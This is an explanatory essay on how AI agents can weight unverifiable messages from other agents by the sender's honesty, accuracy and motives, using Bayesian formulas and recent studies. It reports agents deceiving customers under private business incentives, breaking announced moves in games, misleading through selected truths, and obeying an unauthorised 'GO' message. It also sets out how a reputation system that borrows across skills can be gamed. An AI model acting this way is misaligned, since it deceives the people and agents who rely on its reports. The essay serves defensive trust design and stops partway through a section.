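# Weighting Messages Between AI Agents by the Sender's Honesty or Accuracy

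## Messages that cannot be checked, and two reasons they may be false

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a task by taking actions on its own, such as searching, writing code, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Agents often work among other agents and get much of their information from those agents' reports. An agent can sometimes check a report, but often it cannot do so in time, or at all, so its designer has to decide how far it should believe unchecked reports and on what grounds.

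An agent writing software might find a package, a bundle of code published for others to reuse, and ask other agents whether it is safe to install. If one replies that it is, that agent is the sender, and the agent that must decide how far to believe the reply is the receiver. The reply is an unverifiable message if the receiver cannot check it with acceptable effort before having to act. The reply's trust weight is how strongly it moves the receiver's belief or decision.

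A wrong decision here can do real damage because the install command immediately runs arbitrary code on the machine. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that no mainstream package manager treats this as a security-sensitive step. The risk used to be tolerable because a programmer glanced over the command before running it, but a coding agent runs it without that check.

### Where such messages arise

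Many of these messages pass between agents with the same owner. A lead agent splits up a job, hands the pieces to subagents and reads what they send back. It may have sent a subagent to look into the package to avoid doing the reading itself, so repeating the subagent's work would defeat the purpose.

Other messages pass between agents with different owners. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, covers the case of an agent that negotiates for one person with an agent that represents another. Agents also buy from each other. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such trade, cites a figure of more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on a single platform, with no escrow or verification. Nobody has audited the figure, so it is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

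Thoroughly checking a software package means reading its code and the code of everything it depends on, which can take far longer than the task the package is needed for. The install-time guards that *YUL* (2026) describes automatically block packages flagged by a malware database, but they let through a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. Some claims give the receiver nothing to inspect. If a seller's agent says its owner will not go below a certain price, only the seller's side knows whether that is true, and if the payment is irreversible, a buyer who later learns the claim was false cannot undo the deal.

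### Honesty, accuracy and reliability

Suppose the receiver installs the package and it turns out to be malicious. The sender's message was false, either because the sender lied or because it believed its own answer and was mistaken.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model states, what it believes and what is true. A statement is honest if it matches the model's belief, and a belief is accurate if it matches the truth. Because it is debatable whether a language model believes anything in the human sense, they use a working definition of its belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie.

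Honesty (h) is the probability that the sender reports what it believes, and accuracy (a) is the probability that what it believes is true. Honest and accurate senders are also called "sincere" and "competent". Reliability (r) is the probability that the message is true. It depends on both h and a but is not simply their product, because a sender that lies about a mistaken belief can tell the truth by accident.

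A sender that never lies and is right 80% of the time has a reliability of 0.8, and so does one that always knows the truth but lies one time in five. A receiver that only counts how many messages turned out to be true cannot tell them apart, yet they are not equally safe to rely on. The honest sender makes errors where it lacks knowledge, while the liar chooses when to lie and may do so only about the packages in which it has a stake.

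The two traits vary separately in practice. Ren and colleagues compared 27 language models and found that those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may not show the same pattern. Still, the finding is enough to rule out treating knowledge as a proxy for honesty.

A sender can be honest or dishonest, and accurate or inaccurate, which gives four kinds of sender. The honest and accurate sender has examined the package, or knows its history, and reports what it found. The receiver only has to recognise that this sender is honest and accurate.

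A sender may sincerely give a wrong answer. Language models, for example, are prone to package hallucination, in which they name a package that does not exist or does not fit the programming environment in use. The result can be as bad as a lie because, as *PackMonitor* (2026) warns, an attacker can register the names that models tend to invent.

An accurate but dishonest sender knows that the package is malicious and calls it safe, perhaps because the sender's owner published it. Testing whether models do this requires first ruling out ignorance. KnownLieBench, a set of simulated customer-service cases from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), begins with a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. The case counts only if the model answers correctly. The same model then deals with the customer under a private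 business objective that favours refusing, with no instruction to lie. On average, the eighteen models tested made a false claim about a quarter of the time, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 never made one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half of the cases.

The benchmark also varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent at the start. This had little effect on how often the models lied, but their lies succeeded much more often when the customer was more trusting. Among the eleven models most prone to lying, the success rate rose from about 18% with a distrustful customer to about 58% with a trusting one. An increase was expected, because the customer was designed to check less when it trusted more, but its size gives some idea of how much harm misplaced trust can do.

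The fourth kind of sender is neither honest nor accurate. It is mistaken about the package and would report whatever suited it regardless of what it believed, though its reports are occasionally true by luck.

### True statements that mislead

A sender can also mislead by telling only the truths that serve its own interests. Describing such a sender requires another quantity, benevolence, which is how much the sender cares about the receiver's outcome relative to its own. Benevolence and honesty often go together, but not always. A sender that doesn't care about the receiver may still tell only the truth because it expects someone to check later. A benevolent sender may lie, for example by calling a harmless but badly written package dangerous to steer the receiver to a better one.

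The most troublesome sender is the self-serving one, which chooses what to say or leave out for its own benefit. If asked about the package, the publisher's agent might truthfully reply that thousands of people have downloaded it and that it installed cleanly on three machines, but omit that it copies passwords. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a human example, an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender whose evidence is all verifiable and who influences the receiver by choosing which pieces of a larger pool to disclose, so checking each piece would not help the receiver much.

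A sender who sticks to the truth gives up little persuasive power. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts. If the same holds when the receiver is an AI agent, screening out liars would leave the agent open to most of the same manipulation.

AI agents already mislead in this way without being asked to. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal agents divided up work on behalf of four employees of a simulated company. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a particular colleague because of past harassment. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, only one of the two employees could avoid him, and the other agents kept asking for reasons. Of the 135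 agents that tried to get their employee out of the pairing, 41 made false claims. Another 66 made no specific false claim but misled by presenting some true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither.

Taraz and colleagues count the 66 as deceptive, which seems right. But these agents' statements would pass a test of h that checks only whether a statement matches a belief, and Ren and colleagues deliberately leave omission out of their measure. Calling these agents selfish would also be odd, because they were loyal to their own employee at the expense of everyone else. Any agent that speaks for one party to another faces that temptation. The scenario gave them no comfortable option, so the proportions are a poor guide to how often agents mislead in ordinary work.

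### Updating on a message

One piece of arithmetic underlies most arguments about how much weight a message deserves. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a message is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

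new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the sender calls 80% of safe packages safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. Its "safe" message then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A receiver that starts with even odds that the package is safe moves to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the package appeared yesterday from an unknown publisher and the receiver starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same message moves it to 4 to 9, about 31%. The receiver should act differently in the two cases, even though the message is equally strong evidence in both.

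Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, who tested agents under good and bad advice, apply the same rule to the adviser instead of the claim. A model rates the action that the adviser recommends on a scale from −1 to 1, and a formula turns the rating into likelihoods that the adviser is benevolent or malicious. A rating of 0.6 gives likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, so from even odds the rule again yields 80%, this time for the adviser's good intentions. (Their system then moves its estimate only part of the way towards that figure.)

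High reliability does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. Suppose 99 packages in 100 are safe. A sender that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time, but it would give the same answer about a malicious package, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Selected truths can be uninformative for the same reason. If the publisher's agent could have found three machines on which a malicious package installs cleanly, its report of three clean installs should not change the receiver's odds.

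If two senders reached their answers independently, the receiver can multiply the likelihood ratios of their messages. Two messages with a likelihood ratio of 4 each move even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If one sender merely repeated the other, the receiver has only one message's worth of evidence.

Whether to install the package also depends on the stakes. If a malicious package would do nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the receiver needs to be more than 90% sure that the package is safe, so 80% is not enough.

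### Believing and obeying

Agents send each other instructions as well as claims. A receiver can estimate how likely a claim such as "This package is safe" is to be true, but an instruction such as "Install this package" is neither true nor false. The receiver has to decide whether the sender has the authority to give it, and even a perfectly honest and accurate sender may have none. For Claude, Anthropic makes this depend on the sender's role. Claude gives weight to instructions from its principals, meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Documents, search results and whatever its own subagents send back count as information. If this material contains an instruction, Claude should take into account that the instruction is there, but should not treat it as a command.

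OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent that had reasoned against an unauthorised act went ahead with it after another agent posted a "GO" message. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help with commands, but it does not address false claims. An agent that obeys no other agent can still install the wrong package because another agent told it that the package was safe, or that the owner had already approved it.

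Designers hold four positions on how to weight such claims. Some think trust should follow accuracy, so the receiver should look at how often a sender's messages have proved true and need not ask why the rest were false. Others think trust should follow honesty and motive, because a sender with a good record may be waiting to lie until lying benefits it. A third group wants the receiver to estimate honesty and accuracy separately and then combine them, because lies and errors follow different patterns and call for different responses. A fourth group wants to depend as little as possible on judgements of character and to rely on proof and on incentives not to send false messages.

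## The case for weighting by accuracy

Designers who take this position hold that a receiver needs to know only how often a sender's messages prove true. This rate is the sender's reliability, r. It differs from the accuracy of the sender's beliefs because a false message lowers it whatever the sender believed. These designers consider it unnecessary and speculative to ask why a message was false. A receiver can count false messages, but it cannot observe the beliefs or motives behind them, and researchers disagree about what it would mean for a language model to have a belief.

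Bayes' rule supports weighting by accuracy. A message's likelihood ratio depends on how often the sender errs, not why. If an agent calls one in five malicious packages safe, the ratio is the same whether it lied about those packages or misread their code. Two senders with the same error rates should therefore get the same weight, provided that those rates hold for the message at hand. Most of the serious objections concern that condition.

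### Staying neutral about motives

Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle (2008), in *A cognitive trust and reputation model for the ART testbed*, made this argument for software agents long before language models. Most trust models of the time treated a gap between what an agent promised and what it delivered as a sign of dishonesty, and lowered trust accordingly. Gómez and his co-authors used the gap as a correction instead. The receiver keeps an average of past gaps (quality received minus quality advertised), in which recent dealings count for more, and applies it to the next advertisement:

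expected quality = advertised quality + average past gap.

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and the receiver keeps its estimates within that range. Suppose a seller always advertises 0.9 and delivers 0.6, a gap of −0.3. If the seller now advertises 0.8, the receiver expects 0.5 and can decide whether that is worth the price. The receiver doesn't need to know whether the seller is lying, has lower standards or misjudges its own work.

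The receiver's confidence in each estimate grows with the number of dealings and shrinks if the gap between what the sender claims and what the receiver gets varies a lot. The receiver is therefore more confident in its estimate for a liar that always exaggerates by the same amount than for an honest agent whose errors are scattered. This is correct if the aim is to predict what the receiver will get, because a constant exaggeration can be subtracted.

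The testbed in the title, ART, is a simulated art-appraisal market that researchers launched in 2005 to compare trust models. Each agent appraises paintings for clients and is more accurate on some artistic eras than others, so it buys opinions from other agents. An agent that sells an opinion states how accurate it expects the opinion to be, and may lie. Agents can also buy information about each other's reputations. Better appraisals attract more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end wins. Gómez and colleagues applied their correction to the stated accuracies. One version of their agent won the first Spanish competition in 2006, and another won a combined game in 2007 with more than 20 participants.

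These wins are weaker evidence for neutrality than they seem. Gómez and colleagues think the wins probably came mainly from another part of the design, a "curiosity" rule for deciding when to spend money on getting to know unfamiliar agents. They claim an advantage for their trust model mainly where agents' behaviour changes over time, which it did not in the version of the testbed used in the Spanish competitions. The competitions do show that an agent can do well among possible liars without classifying anyone as a liar.

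The correction works only if the gap is fairly steady. If a seller exaggerates more when it has more to gain, an average that ignores the seller's gain will be wrong when the error is most expensive.

### Faults of any kind

Engineers also design fault-tolerant computer systems without asking why a message is false. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some may be traitors. A component with a "Byzantine" fault may do anything, including stopping, sending garbage, or sending opposite messages to two neighbours. The definition covers both a broken sensor and a hijacked machine, so the engineer does not need to know which one the system contains.

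If messages carry no signatures, the sound components are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all components are faulty. Tolerating one faulty component takes four in total, and tolerating two takes seven. The system needs this many because the designer assumes the worst about every fault, including harmless accidents.

Byzantine fault tolerance supports only part of the case for accuracy. It shows that a system can be safe without judging its components' motives, but it doesn't use track records, so a component that has never failed gets no more say than any other. It also secures agreement without checking whether the agents are right, so if most of them sincerely believe that a malicious package is safe, the protocol will help them agree that it is. Finally, it assumes that fewer than a third of the components are faulty, and a flaw shared by several copies of one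 model could push the number past that limit all at once.

### How much weight a given reliability earns

Suppose a sender is right with probability r whether the package is safe or malicious. Its message then has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r). For independent senders, multiplying the ratios amounts to adding their logarithms. Starting from even odds, the receiver should add up the logarithms on each side and believe the side with the larger total. The best trust weight for each sender is therefore

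w = ln(r / (1 − r)),

a rule that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982.

A sender with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and a sender with 0.6 gets 0.41. If the better sender calls a package malicious and two of the weaker ones call it safe, the odds are 4 to 1 that the better sender is right, so the receiver should side with it. It would take six of the weaker senders to outvote it. A majority vote among these three would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for following the better sender alone.

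A sender that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions gets a weight of zero. One that is right a tenth of the time gets −2.20, so the receiver should believe the opposite of what it reports, and will learn as much from it as from a sender that is right nine times in ten. The neutral argument is clearest here, since a consistent liar is a good source, at least until it notices how the receiver is using its reports.

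Under this rule, the sender that calls every package safe, and is right 99% of the time, would get a weight of 4.60 even though its answers carry no information. The receiver therefore has to keep separate error rates for safe and malicious packages, which takes more counting but still doesn't require investigating motives. The rule also requires senders' errors to be independent, which is harder to satisfy because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Adding their weights then counts one piece of evidence several times.

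The weight also rises steeply as r approaches 1. A receiver that takes a sender's reliability to be 0.999 when it is really 0.9 gives the sender more than three times the weight it should. How the receiver estimates r therefore matters a good deal.

### Estimating reliability from a track record

The usual method is the beta reputation rule, which estimates reliability from the number of past messages that proved right and wrong:

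r = (1 + right) / (2 + right + wrong).

*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) sets out the model behind this rule. The receiver treats the sender's reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and updates its beliefs about that number by Bayes' theorem whenever it learns whether a message was true. If it first treats every value as equally likely, its beliefs always form a curve called a beta distribution, and the rule gives the mean of that curve.

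An unknown sender starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. One correct message raises the estimate to 0.67, whereas using the raw success rate of 100% would make the weight infinite. Nine right and one wrong give an estimate of 0.83 and a weight of 1.61, while 90 right and 10 wrong give an estimate of 0.89 and a weight of 2.11. The longer record gets more weight even though both success rates are 90%.

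A single number still doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give 0.5. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) adds a measure of certainty, which is how far the evidence has moved the probability curve away from a flat line. A single outcome gives a certainty of 0.25, and ten outcomes that all agree give about 0.72, but certainty is lower when outcomes conflict.

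Some systems also rate agents that vouch for others by the accuracy of their recommendations. After using a recommended provider, a client compares the service it received with the recommender's forecast. It counts a fraction of the recommendation as correct and the rest as incorrect, based on how closely the two match. The recommendation counts for more if the recommender claimed to be more certain, so a confident false recommendation lowers its rating more than a tentative one. The client doesn't try to work out whether the recommender lied or guessed badly.

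Agents change, so most such systems give old evidence less weight than new. Wang and colleagues automatically adjust the rate at which old evidence loses weight, based on how erratic the agent has been. In a test on customer ratings of five Amazon sellers, their method predicted the next rating about as well as the best fixed rate did (average error of 0.34 against 0.35), without anyone having to find that rate by hand.

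Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's trustworthiness does not depend on its incentives and that the agent treats everyone alike. Under those conditions, the case for counting alone is very strong. An agent that tells the truth to most clients but lies to its owner's competitors does not meet those conditions.

### Teaching language models to use a record

A language model may ignore its peers' track records even when it is shown them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models the answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with the same peers' answers to other questions from five earlier rounds. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. For the test, they swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the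 record should have done much worse.

When Qwen 2.5-3B could see its peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and improved slightly on coding problems. It had learned to pick the answer that looked better, largely regardless of who gave it. But it was not reasoning independently, since its accuracy in mathematics dropped to 48.7% when both peers were wrong, and to 5.4% when it also saw only their answers.

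To remedy this, Zhou's team proposes Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), which splits the decision into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of its peers' reliability. Because it hasn't seen the current question or answers, it can't judge the peers by how convincing they sound now. In the second, it sees the profile, the question and the current answers, but not the history.

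Training adds a "peer recognition reward" of 1 if the model names the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage and 0 otherwise. When the researchers used the same reward without separating the stages, accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. Accuracy rose to 81.1% when they separated the stages, and to 100% when the model could also see the peers' reasoning.

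A harder set of tests used four peers and questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science). In the "natural" version, one strong model and three weak ones all tried to answer correctly. In the "adversarial" version, one peer argued for the right answer and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. The receiving model followed the same procedure in both and had no hint whether the bad peers were incompetent or deceptive, which makes the experiment a fair test of the case for weighting by accuracy.

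The record helped most against deceptive peers. When the small Qwen 3-4B could see its peers' reasoning, the record raised its MMLU-Pro score from 78.9% to 90.0%. A model from the same family with nearly eight times as many parameters scored 81.1% without the record. When Gemini 3 Pro saw only its peers' answers, the record raised its GPQA score from 90.0% to 100%. Gains against merely weak peers were smaller and less regular, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA (the strong peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers could add little). The tests used only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, and a single GPQA question is worth 2.5 points, so the small differences mean very little.

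Zhou and colleagues then repeated the role swap, and also tested what happens when every peer is wrong. These are the results on GPQA with deceptive peers, where the models saw only the peers' answers:

| Accuracy (%) | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 77.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| ECL | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ECL, roles swapped | 62.5 | 75.0 | 35.0 |
| No history, all peers wrong | 57.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
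| ECL, all peers wrong | 45.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| ECL plus the model's own answer, all peers wrong | 65.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 |

Zhou and colleagues rightly take the fall after the swap as confirmation that the models now use the record. But using the record can also hurt. Gemini 3 Flash gains 10 points from the record while it remains reliable, and loses more than 50 when the trusted peer turns out to be the wrong one. On these figures, the record helps overall only if such reversals happen in fewer than about one case in six. The model recovers part of the loss if it works out its own answer first and then weighs it alongside the others.

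### Keeping the record outside the model

The history in ECL is text in a prompt and covers a few rounds. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) instead stores a running record as numbers, which the system updates after each task, once it learns which peers were right. To score a peer on a new task, the system adds up that peer's past results, +1 for right and −1 for wrong. Each result counts for more if the old task resembles the new one, and for less as it ages. A peer can therefore have a high score for mathematics and a low one for looking up facts. A separate table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, so that the system can give their agreement less weight.

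Feng's team tested three small peer models with different strengths on six benchmarks unlike the training material. Voting weighted by each peer's record got about 61% of answers right, against 59.1% for a simple majority and 57.5% for the best single peer. The improvement is modest, but there was little more to gain from choosing among these peers by competence. Knowing in advance which peer was best on each part of the test, and always following it, would have scored 60.8%.

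Feng and colleagues also changed which peer was reliable. When the change was nearly complete, the record raised the accuracy of the smallest receiving model from 46.2% to 71.1%, because that model otherwise kept choosing the same peer. When half the history supported the old pattern and half the new one, four of the five receiving models did about two to four points worse with the record than without it. Feng and colleagues call this faithfulness, since an ambiguous history should produce an ambiguous memory. That describes the memory fairly, but the receivers still gave more wrong answers. A measure of certainty that drops when the evidence conflicts, like the one Wang and colleagues use, might have led them to fall back on their own judgement.

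Trust weights can also help decide which agents read each other's messages. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026), each of six agents reads messages from only two others per round. The system picks the two by their trust weight, confidence, relevance, cost and how far they disagree with the reader. On school mathematics problems, the group got 84.3% right, compared with 82.0% when every agent read every other, and used less than a third of the text. Without trust weights, it got 81.5%. All the agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a very old model by now, so the reduction in text may carry over to newer models better than the accuracy figures.

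What this system counts as trustworthy is open to question. After each round,

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × [ρ × verifier's score + (1 − ρ) × agreement with the majority],

where λ sets how slowly trust changes and ρ sets how much the verifier counts. A program acts as verifier where it can check the answer, and another language model does so elsewhere. The last term rewards agreement, which is not the same thing as accuracy. If the two terms count equally, an agent that is right against a mistaken majority, and gets full marks from the verifier, earns no more trust than a member of that majority with no marks at all. Gou and Liu acknowledge that the system can amplify agents that were right by accident early on and push minority views out of sight.

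Designers were using agreement among sources as a substitute for accuracy well before language models. Liu describes a reputation system that discards opinions far from the average, on the assumption that most sources are accurate. He contrasts it with TRAVOS, which learns from repeated dealings which sources to believe. TRAVOS is closer to weighting by accuracy, but it needs a long history with each source.

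### Reliability by skill, and an attack on it

An agent may be good at one kind of task and bad at another, so a single reliability figure can mislead even if every agent is honest. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, estimate reliability separately for each skill. In published results for 14 agents on tasks involving everyday apps, sending every task to the best agent overall would have given a success rate of 48.8%. Choosing the best agent for each app would have raised it to 54.2%.

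An agent may have little or no record in a particular skill. Xia and Wang therefore estimate its ability from its average score on that skill and related ones, counting each attempt at a related skill as a tenth of an attempt. In simulations where agents differed a lot, those good at one skill tended to be good at related ones, and each agent had about one attempt per skill, this method cut the loss from choosing the wrong agent by 40% compared with using only attempts at the skill itself. It made little difference when evidence was plentiful, and a fixed rule for counting other skills did harm when the skills were unrelated.

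Borrowing also creates an opening for attack. Suppose an agent has a perfect record in a note-taking app and has never attempted a phone task. All of its evidence about phone tasks is borrowed, so after B note-taking tasks its estimated score is

(0.1 × B × 1) / (0.1 × B) = 1.

The discount and B both cancel. One successful note-taking task puts the agent ahead of every honest competitor, so it then receives phone tasks it cannot do. In Xia and Wang's test, this raised the loss of competence from 0 to 0.94, on a scale that ends at 1. The attacker doesn't need to make any false statements, because its note-taking record can be genuine.

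Limiting how much record an agent can build up does not help, since one task is enough. Borrowing less does not help either, as long as the receiver borrows at all. Of the defences Xia and Wang tested, only refusing to borrow for agents with no direct record in the skill stopped the attack. The attacker can get round this by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needs a large note-taking record to make up for the failure. With 64 successes its estimate is 6.4 / 7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to win. After two failures, 64 successes were not enough.

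The attack is this easy partly because the formula lacks the beta rule's starting values. If the receiver added them, one borrowed success would move an unknown agent from 0.50 to only 0.52. The attack would still be possible, but it would probably take a few dozen tasks instead of one.

### When nobody learns the truth

Every method here except the Byzantine one needs someone to mark past messages right or wrong, and often nobody can. Xia and Wang limit their work to tasks that a program can check, and acknowledge that summaries, translations and similar work can be judged only by customers' opinions. Feng and colleagues varied how often their system learned the correct answer, from 5% to 100% of tasks, and accuracy was higher when it learned the answer more often.

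Missing marks do more damage because they are usually not missing at random. A receiver that heeds a warning and leaves a package alone may never find out whether the warning was justified. If it installs a package that quietly copies passwords, it may well mark the recommendation as correct. Suppose a sender has recommended 100 packages, 10 of them malicious, and the receiver has discovered only two of the 10. The beta rule then gives a reliability of 0.97 and a trust weight of 3.50, where full knowledge would give 0.89 and 2.11. The error favours senders whose false messages are hard to detect, and a competent liar would choose such messages.

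Spot checks are the natural way to avoid this bias. A receiver that cannot inspect every package before acting can still inspect a random few afterwards. If it thoroughly examines one in twenty, it gets ten marks free of this bias from 200 recommendations. Ten is a small sample, but agents that trust each other's marks could pool them.

A receiver can also grade senders on questions it is able to answer itself. In ECL, the model has to judge which peers were right, because the history lists past questions and the peers' answers but not the correct answers. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked out the reliable peer on GPQA at least 85% of the time. Qwen 3-4B did so about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. A weak receiver will therefore struggle to grade a strong sender, although it has the most to gain from relying on one. The method also assumes that senders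 are as reliable on questions the receiver can't answer as on those it can. A sender that can tell which questions the receiver can answer could be reliable only on those.

Neither remedy works for a claim whose truth may never come out, such as a seller's statement of the lowest price it will accept. The receiver can only judge such a claim by the seller's record on other matters.

### When the stakes rise

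A sender that has been right about a hundred trivial packages may still be unreliable about the one that will handle payments. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives some reason for concern.

One paper reports a simulated market in which language models acted as sellers, restrained only by their reputations. The researchers probed the sellers' plans and detected an intention to exploit "value imbalance" at a rate of about 23%, although nobody had told the sellers to do so. This figure measures intentions, not completed frauds. In work on reputation systems, "value imbalance" usually refers to ratings that count a cheap sale as much as an expensive one, so that a seller can earn a good rating on cheap sales and then cheat on expensive ones.

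Defenders of the accuracy position can reply that stakes are another condition, like skill, and that the receiver should keep a separate record for high-stakes messages. But such messages are rare. Under the beta rule, a sender needs 98 correct messages and no false ones to reach a reliability of 0.99, which takes more than eight years at one high-stakes message a month. In practice, the receiver also has to use the low-stakes record.

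Whether a sender's everyday record is a good guide when the stakes are high depends on why its messages are sometimes false. An agent that misreads code will probably misread it just as often when a lot of money is involved, so its record is still a good guide. But an agent that lies when it benefits may have an accurate everyday record and then lie the first time the gain is large enough, and some agents may build up a record for that purpose. So motive, which the accuracy position set aside as unnecessary, matters in the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

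The receiver could try to measure, across many senders, how well low-stakes reliability has predicted high-stakes reliability. Xia and Wang tried the equivalent for skills, with a version of their system that borrowed evidence from one skill to judge another only to the extent that the data showed the two were correlated. Among the honest agents, performance on note-taking and phone tasks was closely correlated, so the system borrowed freely between them and the attacker still won.

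## The case for weighting by honesty and motive

Designers who hold this position argue that a track record predicts a sender's errors fairly well but not its lies. A dishonest sender chooses when to lie, and it often gains most when the lie does the receiver the most harm.

Suppose two agents each vouch for 100 packages, five of which will handle payments. Both agents give five false answers. One is honest, and its errors fall at random. The other has a stake in payments and lies about exactly those five packages. Both have a reliability of 0.95, so the logarithmic rule gives both a trust weight of 2.94. But on payment packages, the honest agent is still right about 95% of the time, while the liar is never right. A separate record for payment packages would expose the liar, but only after it had lied about several of them. A receiver that knew about the stake could guess in advance which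 answers to doubt.

The same goes for a sender whose interests change. If the owner of a reliable agent buys a payments company, the agent's record shows how it behaved before it had anything to gain.

The receiver can also use motive to judge a stranger that has no record. The beta rule starts such an agent at a weight of zero, but the receiver may well know who owns the agent and whether that owner earns anything if the receiver takes the advice.

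### Honesty that changes with the game

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that honesty is a stable trait in language models, so a record of past honesty may not be enough. In the study, GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six classic games in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, heard the other announcements and then made its actual move. The announcements were cheap talk, meaning that they were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs.

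Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or all of them lose, it broke 61.9% of its announcements. Llama-4-Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2% in one game to 98.6% in another. A receiver that had watched Claude play only Weakest Link would have given it a perfect honesty score, which would have been useless for judging its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

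Agents had planned most of these broken announcements. In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements followed a private plan in which the agent had written that it would announce one move and make another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its deviations. The instructions encouraged such planning, because each agent was told to maximise its own outcome and was asked separately what it would do and what it would say.

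In a companion study of single-round games, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of them usually showed no sign in their written reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise, though the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have regarded them as promises. In games with only two possible moves, the models took profitable chances to deviate more than 70% of the time. Payoffs therefore seem to predict broken promises whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive. This fits the position fairly well, since a receiver can often find out what a sender stands to gain but can hardly ever see what it intends.

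But a broken announcement does not always reveal a bad motive. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, though all of them do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of five Llama agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and they earned almost the maximum that the group could share. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, the agents became honest without becoming more benevolent. They stopped lying within a few rounds because they began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs did not change.

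The models also differed in how they treated each other's announcements. Llama behaved as if they were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, against 2.62 for each Claude agent, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Letting Llama announce last made things slightly worse. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, where believing an announcement does not directly raise the payoffs of agents that break theirs. Still, a receiver has to know whether the sender meant its announcements as promises before it can infer motives from broken ones.

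### How a commission weakens a recommendation

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents a three-step model of how much a receiver should believe advice from a sender with its own interests. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean adjusting belief in a message to the competence and motives of its source, and this model deals with motives.

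It starts with what the sender wants. If the receiver takes action a, the receiver gets a reward R_L(a) and the sender gets R_S(a). The sender cares about a mixture of the two:

joint reward = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a),

where λ is the sender's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic).

Next comes the sender's choice of what to say. The sender imagines a trusting receiver, works out what that receiver would do after each possible message, and favours messages that lead to a high joint reward:

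probability of a message ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward).

The number β sets how consistently the sender picks the best message for its purposes. At zero it would choose at random.

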